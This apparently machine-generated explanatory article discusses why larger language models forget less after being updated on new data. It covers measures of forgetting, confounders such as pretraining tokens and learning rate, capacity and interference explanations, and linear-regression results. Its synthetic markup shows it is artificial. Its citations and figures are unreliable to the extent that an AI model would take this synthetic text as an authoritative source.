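# Why larger models forget less when they are updated with new information, and what else could explain it

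## What it means for a model to forget after an update

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier abilities when it trains on new material. Researchers first described it in small networks in the late 1980s. It still matters because developers usually train a large model further after the main run to add a language, a subject or a skill, and performance elsewhere often drops. Larger models often lose less. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found this for pretrained image classifiers in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. Researchers disagree about why it happens, and much of the disagreement is about what an experimenter measured and what else differed between the small model and the large one.

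Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which a large model has billions. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, sets these parameters. The training program runs the model over a vast body of text, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It does this in steps. The batch size is the amount of text used in each step, and the learning rate controls how far the parameters move.

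The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss, where lower is better. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over a text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 3.0 nats if it gave a probability of one in twenty. A rise of 0.1 nats means that the typical probability of the right token has fallen by about a tenth, whatever the starting loss.

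An update is any further training of a pretrained model on new data, whether its developers call it fine-tuning or continual pretraining. Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier data or tasks that an update causes. In the simplest kind of update, the training program calculates every step from the new text alone. It doesn't measure how the step affects predictions on older text, although the model uses the same parameters to predict old and new text. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, describe two extremes of the learning rate. At a rate of zero, the model learns nothing and forgets nothing. At a large enough rate, it learns the new task, but its parameters may change enough to hurt performance on old tasks.

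Replay means mixing old data, or substitute text that the model itself generates, into the update. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found that a mix with as little as 1% pretraining text was enough to prevent most forgetting of the pretraining data.

The usual explanation for why larger models forget less is the capacity-volume intuition: a fixed volume of new information should displace less prior knowledge in a larger model because it fills a smaller share of the model's capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, an update carrying 100 million bits would take up 2.5% to 5% of the capacity of a 1-billion-parameter model, but only 0.25% to 0.5% of that of a 10-billion-parameter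 model. Bethune and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis, that small models must divide their capacity between tasks, while large ones can take on a new task and keep most of what they had.

### Measuring the loss

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that decades of study have produced no unified definition of forgetting. Experiments on model size use about four measures of it.

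The most direct is the rise in loss on old data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, write it as

$$\text{forget} = \text{average over old domains of } (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}),$$

where $L$ is the loss in nats on text held back from training. They define learning as the mirror image, the fall in loss on new text. This measure picks up small changes that a test of right and wrong answers would miss. It does require old text, though, and the pretraining data of many models is secret, so experimenters often have to substitute something similar. It also has a scaling problem. Progress gets more expensive as loss falls: as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out, bringing a model from 10 nats to 9 takes far less data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training performs) than bringing it from 3 to 2. A tenth of a nat lost by a good model is therefore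 a bigger setback, in terms of the work needed to win it back, than a tenth lost by a poor one.

Pretraining compute lost is an attempt to fix this. The experimenter fits a curve that relates loss to compute, for example $L = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, and reads off how much compute would have produced the loss that the model has after the update. The surviving fraction is then

$$\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}\right)^{-1/\beta}.$$

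In Marek and colleagues' measure of forgetting, a value of 90% means that the updated model has the same loss as a model pretrained on 10% fewer tokens.

Converting a rise in loss into lost pretraining compute can reverse the ranking of which model forgot more. For example, if $\beta$ were 0.05 (a value chosen only for illustration) and a small model's loss rose from 3.0 to 3.11 nats while a large model's rose from 2.4 to 2.5, the small model would have forgotten slightly more as measured by loss. But it would have lost about 51% of its pretraining compute, and the large model about 56%. The ranking can also depend on whether the loss of compute is counted as a share or as an absolute amount. Bethune and colleagues found that their smallest models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress, a far larger share than the big models lost, but the big models lost more hours of computing time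 because each bit of their progress had taken much more compute.

The measure of forgetting that most users of a model would recognise is the drop in benchmark accuracy, which is the model's score on a fixed set of questions before the update minus its score on the same questions afterwards. Gains can cancel losses in this measure. If an update makes a model fail 15 questions on a 100-question test that it used to get right, and get 12 right that it used to fail, accuracy falls by only 3 points. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts right-to-wrong flips separately and subtracts those that guessing would produce. On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, its formula implies that about 6.7 of the original 80 points were lucky guesses, and that luck alone accounts for about 2 points of right-to-wrong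 flips. A small model that began near chance can also look robust because it has little accuracy to lose.

How much a model appears to forget also depends on the test. Joshi and colleagues found most of the damage in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or mathematics, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. The relation between size and forgetting also depends on the ability tested. *CapTrack* (2026) found that smaller models lost more in their handling of citations, but it found no steady relation between size and forgetting for most other abilities. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained on an artificial grammar. They found that an update quickly stopped the models from producing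 certain patterns, while the internal representations of those patterns lasted far longer.

Every measure so far has a serious weakness: it describes a single run, with one learning rate and one stopping point. Joshi and colleagues updated the same 7-billion-parameter model on a tool-use task with two different settings, and the results differed by about 1 percentage point on the new task and about 9 on the old ones. If they had used one setting for a small model and the other for a large one, the gap would have looked like an effect of size.

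Ramasesh and colleagues introduced the forgetting frontier, which measures forgetting across many training settings. For each learning rate, and at many points during the update, the experimenter plots a model's performance on the old task against its performance on the new one. The frontier is the outer edge of these points, which shows the best old-task performance the model can keep at each level of new-task performance. Comparing frontiers is fairer than comparing single runs if the search was equally thorough for every model.

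A frontier also reflects how well the model performed before the update. A model that was better beforehand starts higher on the plot, so its whole frontier can lie above a weaker model's even if both lose the same amount. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off between gaining new abilities and losing old ones looked the same at every size tested.

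### "The same new information"

The capacity-volume intuition compares models that receive a fixed amount of new information. Experimenters have fixed at least three different things under that description.

The simplest is to fix the tokens. Han and colleagues gave models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters the same 40 million tokens of Korean text. The material is then identical, but the amount that is new to each model may not be. A model's total loss on a text is also the length of the shortest code that could convey the text to someone who already has the model. At 3 nats per token, 40 million tokens come to about 173 million bits, and at 2 nats to about 115 million. The better model has less left to learn from the same pages. (Most of those bits are unpredictable detail that a single reading would not store, so they are a loose ceiling on what the update adds.)

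Comparing models after the same number of training steps is convenient, but the results are hard to interpret. Larger models often train with larger batches. If a small model trains on 32 passages per step and a large one on 112, the large model trains on 3.5 times as much text in the same number of steps. The learning rate may also differ, in which case the same number of steps changes the parameters by different amounts.

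The remaining option is to train each model until it reaches the same level on the new material. Marek and colleagues do this in their comparisons of model size, stopping each run at a target loss. Kalajdzievski, in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), found that forgetting rose almost linearly as loss on the new data fell, and that the number of parameters trained made little difference to this relationship. Runs that trained more parameters forgot more, mainly because they learned more. If an experiment doesn't account for the level reached, a model may therefore seem to remember more only because it learned less.

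But two models that reach the same loss may have improved by different amounts. Suppose the target is 2.8 nats, and the small model starts at 3.6 and the large one at 3.1. The small model has to improve by 0.8 nats and the large one by 0.3. The large model will probably need fewer steps, and it may forget less simply because it needed less improvement. None of the three choices holds constant the number of bits the model ends up storing, which is what the capacity-volume intuition is about.

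### What changes along with size

A confounder is a factor that varies together with model size and also affects forgetting. There are many, because developers scale more than parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes earlier gains in AI performance largely to the combination of larger models, more data and more computing power. Even in Bethune and colleagues' tidy experiment, many factors changed at once across the models they built.

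| | Smallest model | Largest model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 41 million | 1.27 billion | 31 |
| Width (numbers per token in each layer) | 512 | 2,048 | 4 |
| Depth (layers) | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| Batch size (passages) | 32 | 112 | 3.5 |
| Peak pretraining learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| Pretraining tokens | 5.1 billion | 100 billion | 20 |
| Pretraining compute (operations) | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ | 7.62 × 10²⁰ | 610 |
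| New tokens per parameter in a 30-million-token update | 0.73 | 0.024 | 0.03 |

Compute grows fastest. The standard approximation is

$$\text{compute} = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

At 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model trains on 20 billion tokens and uses 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A 10-billion-parameter model trains on 200 billion tokens and uses 1.2 × 10²² operations, which is 100 times as many, because compute scales with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If the larger model forgets less after an update, the cause may be its size or the extra 180 billion tokens of pretraining.

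Training every size on the same text removes that problem, but it gives smaller models more tokens per parameter. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), all the models in Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released for studies of this kind, trained on 300 billion tokens, and all the models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family reportedly trained on 36 trillion. That is roughly 1,900 pretraining tokens per parameter for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 25 for the 12-billion one, and 60,000 for the 0.6-billion Qwen3 model and about 1,100 for the 32-billion one. Marek and colleagues put the compute-optimal amount, which gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget, at 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. The small models in both families are therefore much more overtrained, meaning pretrained far beyond the compute-optimal amount, so a study that compares sizes within either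 family also compares degrees of overtraining.

Larger models usually start an update with a lower loss on both old and new text, which affects every measure described above.

The learning rate of the update also tends to vary with model size, sometimes because of a rule that looks neutral. Bethune and colleagues set it to one thirtieth of the peak pretraining rate. Their two largest models had a lower peak rate in pretraining, so they were also updated at a lower rate, 0.00001 compared with about 0.00003 for the others. Han and colleagues instead searched for the best rate for each model, which is reasonable but can also give large and small models different rates.

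A larger model can be wider but have fewer layers. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) lists a Pythia model with 410 million parameters as having 24 layers of width 1,024, and one with 1 billion parameters as having 16 layers of width 2,048.

New tokens per parameter, the amount of text in the update divided by model size, is hard to classify as a confounder or a cause. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, it falls from 0.25 for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest, and they warn that under a fixed budget "exposure and model size co-vary". It is a confounder if size protects a model in some other way. On the capacity-volume intuition, however, it is close to being the cause itself, because the large model forgets less when the new text is small relative to its size. Giving a model with ten times the parameters ten times the new text should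 then cancel most of its advantage. That test would not isolate the ratio, though, because ten times the text at the same batch size also means ten times as many steps.

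## The view that larger models have more room

The capacity-volume intuition is a theorem in linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, where the same new examples do a tenth as much damage to a model with ten times as many parameters. Language models are far more complicated, but measurements of how many bits they can store and how much less they forget as they get larger both give the intuition some support.

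### An exact case

A linear regression model multiplies each of $p$ input features by a weight and adds up the results to predict a number. The weights are its parameters. Suppose the weights $w_{\text{old}}$ solve an old task perfectly and different weights, $w_{\text{new}}$, would solve a new task perfectly. The update consists of $n$ random examples of the new task. Because $n$ is smaller than $p$, infinitely many sets of weights fit all the new examples exactly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, ends at whichever of these sets is closest to where it started. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) builds on this fact.

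The reason is geometric. Each example is a vector with $p$ coordinates, and the step it causes is a multiple of that same vector. However many steps the training takes, the total change is therefore some combination of the $n$ example vectors. The weights never move in any direction at right angles to all of them. In the directions that the examples do cover, the weights must end up agreeing with $w_{\text{new}}$, or they wouldn't fit the examples. So the total change is the projection (the shadow, roughly) of the gap between the two solutions onto the $n$-dimensional space that the new examples span:

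$$w_{\text{after}} - w_{\text{old}} = P\,(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}),$$

where $P$ is the projection. If the examples are random, this space has a random orientation, and projecting a vector onto $n$ random dimensions out of $p$ keeps, on average, a fraction $n/p$ of its squared length. If the features are also independent and have a variance of 1, the error on the old task is simply the squared distance that the weights have moved. Hence

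$$\text{expected old-task error} = \frac{n}{p}\,\lVert w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}} \rVert^2.$$

Take 100 new examples and a squared distance of 1 between the solutions. In a model with 1,000 parameters, the old-task error rises from 0 to 0.1. In a model with 10,000 parameters, it rises to 0.01. (The general formula in Lin and colleagues has further terms, for noisy data and for a model that learned the old task imperfectly. Neither applies here.)

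This argument depends mainly on the assumption that the new examples point in random directions. If even one of them pointed exactly along the gap between the two solutions, the projection would keep the whole gap, and the model would forget just as much with a million parameters as with a thousand. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) proved an upper bound on forgetting that doesn't require random data. For $T$ tasks in $d$ dimensions that repeat in a cycle for $k$ iterations, the bound is $T^2 \min(1/\sqrt{k},\, d/k)$. Adding dimensions never lowers this bound, although adding iterations does.

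How much extra parameters help also depends on how similar the tasks are. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) created a second task by rotating the first task's data within a randomly chosen subspace, then calculated the expected forgetting for the worst possible data. When the rotation covers every dimension, which makes the tasks as different as possible, forgetting goes to zero as the number of parameters grows. When it covers half the dimensions, forgetting levels off at 0.0625 (in units scaled to the old task) however many parameters the model has. Extra parameters therefore help least when the new data is partly similar to the old, as it presumably is in a realistic update, such as training a general English model on legal English.

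The formula also assumes that extra parameters don't widen the gap between the old and new solutions. This is true in Lin and colleagues' model because the extra parameters belong to irrelevant features whose correct weight is zero in both tasks, but it isn't guaranteed in a neural network.

This comparison gives both models the same number of new examples, but the larger model learns less from them. In this linear model, the error on the new task falls by exactly as much as the error on the old task rises. With 100 examples, the 1,000-parameter model removes 10% of its new-task error, and the 10,000-parameter model removes only 1%. Both fit the 100 examples perfectly, but the larger one has learned a tenth as much about the underlying task. It would need 1,000 examples to learn as much as the smaller one, and by then it would have forgotten just as much. Greater size therefore reduces forgetting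 for a given number of examples, but not for a given amount of learning.

Neural networks can behave in a similar way under favourable conditions. In *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, Goldfarb and Hand (2022) trained small networks on ten tasks in a row, each using the same images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently. Widening the layers from 400 to 3,600 units, with no other precaution, recovered a significant part of the accuracy that specialised methods against forgetting achieve. Their explanation is that random subspaces of a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so training on one task barely disturbs another. They proved a bound proportional to $\sqrt{n/p}$ for a related linear model, but it is loose and only drops below the error of an untrained model once there are more than 4,300 parameters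 per example. They acknowledge that other researchers regard shuffled-pixel tasks as a best case.

### Measuring room in bits

Applying this reasoning to a language model requires substitutes for $p$ and $n$. The natural candidates are the number of bits the model can store and the number of bits of new information in the update.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can store by training them on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and knowing one sequence doesn't help predict another. If a trained model makes it possible to encode a sequence in 200 bits, it must have stored the other 504. As the training set grows, the total number of stored bits rises and then levels off at the model's capacity. For models with between about 100,000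 and 20 million parameters, capacity was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits of computer memory for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts instead. They trained models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer, and calculated the fewest bits a model would need to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. This came to 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it had appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk text and each fact appeared 100 times, models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the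 knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) that had to memorise random labels. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) started with a 2.2-million-parameter model already trained on Wikipedia text. When they trained all its parameters on random sequences, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as Morris and colleagues found in models trained from scratch. LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen, stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. An adapter's capacity varied by half depending on which layers it modified, even at nearly the same parameter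 count.

The 3.95 figure doesn't show that pretraining leaves a model's capacity free, because it counts only the new information stored, and a model can store that much by overwriting everything it had. Filling a model also takes a lot of training. Tan and colleagues trained their models for 256,000 steps, and the amounts stored after 16,000 steps were 14% to 34% lower.

Each of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contains about 48 bits of information besides the name: 16 for the birth date and the rest for the birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. An update with a million such biographies would therefore contain about 48 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 2.4% of the capacity of a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.24% for one with 10 billion.

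The amount of new information a model has to store is harder to estimate for ordinary text. At a loss of 3 nats per token, 3 million tokens contain about 13 million bits, so the model would need at most 0.3% to 0.7% of the capacity of a 1-billion-parameter model that holds 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in a dataset into structure that a model with limited computing power can learn and a remainder that looks random to it. In tests on web text, chess games and images, the structure was a tiny fraction of the total. A model that passes over the same text many times will also memorise some of the remainder, so the size of an update lies somewhere between the structure alone and the full 13 million bits.

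### A law for forgetting

The most detailed numbers in favour of the capacity view come from Bethune and colleagues. They pretrained their five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on general web text, then updated each one separately on 12 kinds of text, including arXiv papers, e-mails, computer code and court opinions. For each kind they tried five amounts of new text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five levels of replay, from none to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. Each run lasted 12,000 steps, usually with many passes over the same text. They measured the results at the point where the loss on unseen text of the new kind was lowest, before overfitting set in.

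They found that one formula fits the rise in loss on the pretraining data:

$$\text{rise in old loss} = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

Here $D$ is the number of distinct new tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $p$ is now the share of replay in the training mix. The other five letters are constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with the number of parameters.

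For arXiv papers, the constants are $A = 1{,}523$, $B = 544$, $\alpha = 0.74$, $\beta = 0.30$ and $E = 0.06$. The table applies them to an update of 3 million tokens without replay. At 3 nats per token, the update could contain at most 13 million bits, and the table also shows how much of each model's capacity that would fill.

| Parameters | Capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter (million bits) | Share filled by 13 million bits | Rise in old loss before $E$ (nats) | Rise including $E$ (nats) |
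|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 82–164 | 8–16% | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 109 million | 218–436 | 3–6% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 334 million | 668–1,336 | 1–2% | 0.066 | 0.13 |
| 665 million | 1,330–2,660 | 0.5–1% | 0.040 | 0.10 |
| 1.27 billion | 2,540–5,080 | 0.3–0.5% | 0.0245 | 0.084 |

The part of the forgetting that depends on size falls by a factor of nearly 13 from the smallest model to the largest. Total forgetting, which includes the constant $E$, falls by a factor of only about 4.4, because $E$ makes up around 70% of the largest model's forgetting. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, and raising it again undoes some of the benefit, even if the model continues training on its old data. This part of the forgetting doesn't come from new information, and more parameters don't reduce it.

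Forgetting also depends on the kind of new text. With the same amount of new text, 3 million tokens, and before adding $E$, the 41-million-parameter model loses about 0.64 nats if the text is mathematics problems and 0.10 nats if it is Wikipedia. On the capacity view, this would be because Wikipedia contains less that is new to a model pretrained on web text. On the linear formula, the explanation would be slightly different: the old and new solutions are closer together when the new text is Wikipedia.

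In the law, replay multiplies model size. For arXiv text, the multiplier for 1% replay is $1 + 544 \times 0.01 = 6.44$, so the 41-million-parameter model trained with 1% replay forgets as little as a 264-million-parameter model trained without it. Across the 12 kinds of text, the multiplier for 1% replay ranges from 3.6 for court opinions to 92 for mathematics problems. Bethune and colleagues attribute this effect to capacity. In their explanation, replay assigns some of the parameters to the old data, and those parameters are especially efficient because pretraining has already adapted them to that data.

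The law can also be used to test the simplest form of this intuition, that forgetting depends only on the amount of new text relative to the size of the model, $D/N$. In that case $\alpha$ would equal $\beta$, but $\alpha$ is larger for all 12 kinds of text. The two are closest for mathematics problems, at 0.74 and 0.44, and furthest apart in proportion for Wikipedia, at 0.53 and 0.10. For arXiv text, a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the new text would forget only 36% as much as the smaller model, before adding $E$. It would take nearly 300 times as much text to cancel the larger model's advantage.

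Someone who holds the capacity view could reply that tokens are a poor measure of information. The second million tokens of arXiv papers repeat much of the vocabulary, style and notation of the first million, so the information in the update should grow more slowly than the number of tokens. If it grew as $D^{0.41}$, the arXiv exponents would be exactly what the capacity view requires. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the test, because the exponent 0.41 comes from the data it is supposed to explain. Independently measuring how many bits the models took in would settle the question.

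We also can't tell from Bethune and colleagues' runs whether model size ($N$) or the amount of pretraining text gave the protection, because the two grew almost in step. The target was 100 pretraining tokens per parameter at every size (the actual figures run from 124 for the smallest model to 79 for the largest). A law with an exponent of 0.30 for parameters and 0.44 for pretraining tokens would fit the arXiv runs about as well as the published law, which gives parameters the full 0.74. In that alternative law, the part that depends on parameters would be a pure $D/N$ ratio after all. Bethune and colleagues say they kept to one pretraining budget per size because that is common practice and a full grid would have cost too much.

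The lower learning rate of the two largest models is another confounder. To check their law, Bethune and colleagues fitted it to only the three smaller models, with at most 3 million new tokens, and used it to predict the old loss of the two larger models with 9 and 30 million. The predictions were off by 0.83% on average. That suggests the change in learning rate didn't matter much, but the check isn't very sensitive. For a loss of about 3 nats, 0.83% is 0.025 nats, as large as the entire size-dependent part of the forgetting that the law gives for the largest model in the table. The fit is much more informative about the small models, whose forgetting is many times larger than the error.

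### Much larger updates

An older experiment compared two model sizes with updates about 10,000 times as large as Bethune and colleagues' largest. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues pretrained a 405-million-parameter model and a 9.6-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed collection of mostly English text. They then trained both on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources. Both models had the same peak learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

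Without replay, the smaller model's loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 nats, from 2.17 to 2.44, and the larger model's by 0.23, from 1.75 to 1.98. The larger model also learned more, with its loss on SlimPajama falling by 0.24 nats, compared with 0.20 for the smaller model. So, unlike the larger model in the linear case, it didn't forget less simply because it learned less. With 5% replay, the rise in loss on the Pile shrank to 0.06 nats for the smaller model and 0.04 for the larger.

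Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that larger models forget less, but they note that the difference is small. It is very small for models that differ 24-fold in size. If forgetting fell with size as steeply as in Bethune and colleagues' arXiv runs, the larger model would have forgotten about a tenth as much as the smaller one. Which model forgot less also depends on the measure. As a percentage of its starting value, the loss rose slightly more in the larger model (13.1%) than in the smaller one (12.4%). If the loss of both models follows the same power law in compute, the larger model therefore lost the equivalent of a slightly greater share of its pretraining compute.

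The small gap is consistent with the capacity view, because the update contained far more information than either model could store, leaving neither with spare room. At the larger model's starting loss of 2.24 nats per token, 300 billion tokens contain about 970 billion bits, while that model can store 19 to 38 billion. But the smaller model also had a disadvantage besides its size, having seen about 740 pretraining tokens per parameter compared with the larger model's 31.

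The kind of new text affected forgetting much more than model size did. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained the 405-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of German, its loss on the Pile rose by 1.39 nats, five times as much as after the 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama.

A developer who wants to limit forgetting can use extra compute for a larger model or for replay. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two in models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. Making replay 25% of each batch lowered the final average loss on the three languages more efficiently than enlarging the model did, but raising replay from 25% to 50% was a worse use of compute than adding parameters.

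### Two hidden premises

Lack of room can explain forgetting only if the model is nearly full when the update begins. Suppose that pretraining has used half the capacity of a 1-billion-parameter model, leaving 1 to 2 billion bits free. An update of 13 million bits would fit into the free half at least 75 times over, so the model would not need to overwrite anything, and the extra room in a model ten times larger would make no difference. Marek and colleagues explicitly argue that small models approach their maximum capacity in long pretraining and must then overwrite old information to absorb new information. They tested this claim on small models that they had deliberately saturated.

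Multiplying the number of parameters by 2 or 3.6 bits estimates how much a model can store, but not how much it has stored. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses how far a trained model can be compressed to estimate how much it has learned. It finds that the compressed size depends strongly on the data and is small for a model trained on random strings, which contain nothing to learn. A flat estimate of 1 to 4 bits per parameter mostly reflects the size of the model and hardly changes with the data. Allen-Zhu and Li's results also suggest that a model can be far from full after a great deal of training if most facts appear rarely or among junk.

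Even a full model could replace a lot of old information with new information without any measured forgetting. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity ran out. With more text, they stored less about each passage and began to learn patterns that apply to many. Experimenters normally measure forgetting on unseen text of the same kind as the old training data, and a model that loses its memory of particular passages may do no worse on such text.

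The other premise is that training writes new information where it does the least harm. Spare capacity protects old knowledge only if the update uses it. Without replay, nothing steers the update away from the parameters that old predictions rely on. Gradient descent in linear regression finds the smallest change that fits the new examples, which is not necessarily the least harmful one. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that when a linear model has at least twice as many parameters as the old data has independent directions, some set of weights almost certainly solves both tasks perfectly. Training on one task and then the other can still fail to find those weights, which is why forgetting in their model levels off at 0.0625 for half-similar tasks even with unlimited parameters.

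Replay gives some idea of how much this premise matters in language models. According to Bethune and colleagues' law, 1% replay removes about three-quarters of the size-dependent forgetting in the 41-million-parameter model after an update on 3 million tokens of arXiv text, with almost no effect on how well the model learns the new text. Because replay adds no parameters, the model had room for most of the old knowledge that it lost without replay, but ordinary training overwrote it.

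## The view that larger models keep old and new information apart

A model with spare capacity can still lose old knowledge if training on new material changes the parameters that knowledge depends on. Researchers call this interference. On this view, larger models forget less because there is less interference between old and new information, and spare capacity matters only indirectly.

Interference can occur even in a model with just two weights, which multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The old example has inputs (1, 0) and the right answer is 1, so weights of (1, 0) get it right. The new example has inputs (1, 1) and the right answer is 0, but the model's answer is 1. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so it lowers both weights equally and stops at (0.5, −0.5). The new answer is now right, but the old one has fallen from 1 to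 0.5. The model could have fit both examples with weights of (1, −1). If the new inputs had been (0, 1), training would have left the first weight unchanged, and therefore the old answer too.

In a real network, the gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. A small training step on new data, at learning rate $\eta$, has this effect on the old loss:

$$\text{change in old loss} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

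If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the new data also improves the old task. If they point in opposite directions, the old task gets worse, and if they are at right angles, it hardly changes. (When a model has learned the old task perfectly, as in the two-weight example, the old gradient is zero. The damage then comes from the curvature of the old loss, which this approximation leaves out.)

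*FOGO* (2026) applies this reasoning to a model that trains on common and rare data together. The loss on the rare data rises if

$$g_{\text{rare}} \cdot g_{\text{common}} < -\frac{p_{\text{rare}}}{p_{\text{common}}}\,\lVert g_{\text{rare}} \rVert^2,$$

where the $p$'s are the shares of the two kinds of data. A convenient measure of overlap is the cosine, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If the two gradients are equally large and 1% of the data is rare, a cosine below about −0.01 is enough to make the rare task worse. Very mild conflict can therefore do damage.

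According to *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), forgetting is worst when two tasks rely on the same internal features but need them to contribute in opposite ways. A feature that receives no gradient from the new task is safe. The same analysis gives a reason why width might help. If the new task reads the model's internal state in $p$ different ways and that state has $m$ dimensions, at least $m - p$ dimensions receive no gradient from it. With 100 readings, at least 92 dimensions are safe in a model of width 192, and at least 1,948 in one of width 2,048.

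### Which features a small model keeps

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give a detailed account of how size could reduce interference. They ask why larger models learn rare tasks that smaller ones never learn, however long they train. They argue that a small model learns something from each rare example but forgets it before the next one arrives.

They begin with a simple model trained on a mixture of regression tasks. Task $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the training examples. To solve it, the model has to pick out several features of the input. The strength of feature $j$, $\lambda_{k,j}$, is how much the task's loss rises if the model misses it. All the tasks share an encoder that compresses the input to $N$ numbers, so a model of width $N$ has places for $N$ features. The features are all orthogonal, so they conflict only by competing for places.

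Because the total loss counts each task in proportion to its frequency, missing a feature costs

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}.$$

Huang and colleagues call this the feature's utility and prove that the best encoder of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the examples and has three features, while a rare task makes up 10% and has one.

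| Feature | Frequency | Strength | Utility | Width 2 | Width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | kept | kept |
| Common B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | kept | kept |
| Rare | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | missed | kept |
| Common C | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | missed | missed |

The rare feature is as strong as A and twice as strong as B, but a model of width 2 has a lower total loss if it keeps B (0.145) than if it replaces B with the rare feature (0.495).

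The next step is to work out how much training on the common task changes the encoder. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks, $G$, obeys

$$\lVert G \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta},$$

where $\mu_1$ is the highest utility of any common feature and $\delta$ is the total utility of the common features that the encoder still misses. In the example, a model of width 1 that has learned A still misses 0.495, so the limit is 1.33. A model of width 2 that has learned A and B misses only 0.045, and the limit is 0.40. With all three common features in place, the limit is zero. Once a model has learned the common tasks well, then, further training on them hardly moves it. This is only an upper limit, though, and the actual gradient is often smaller.

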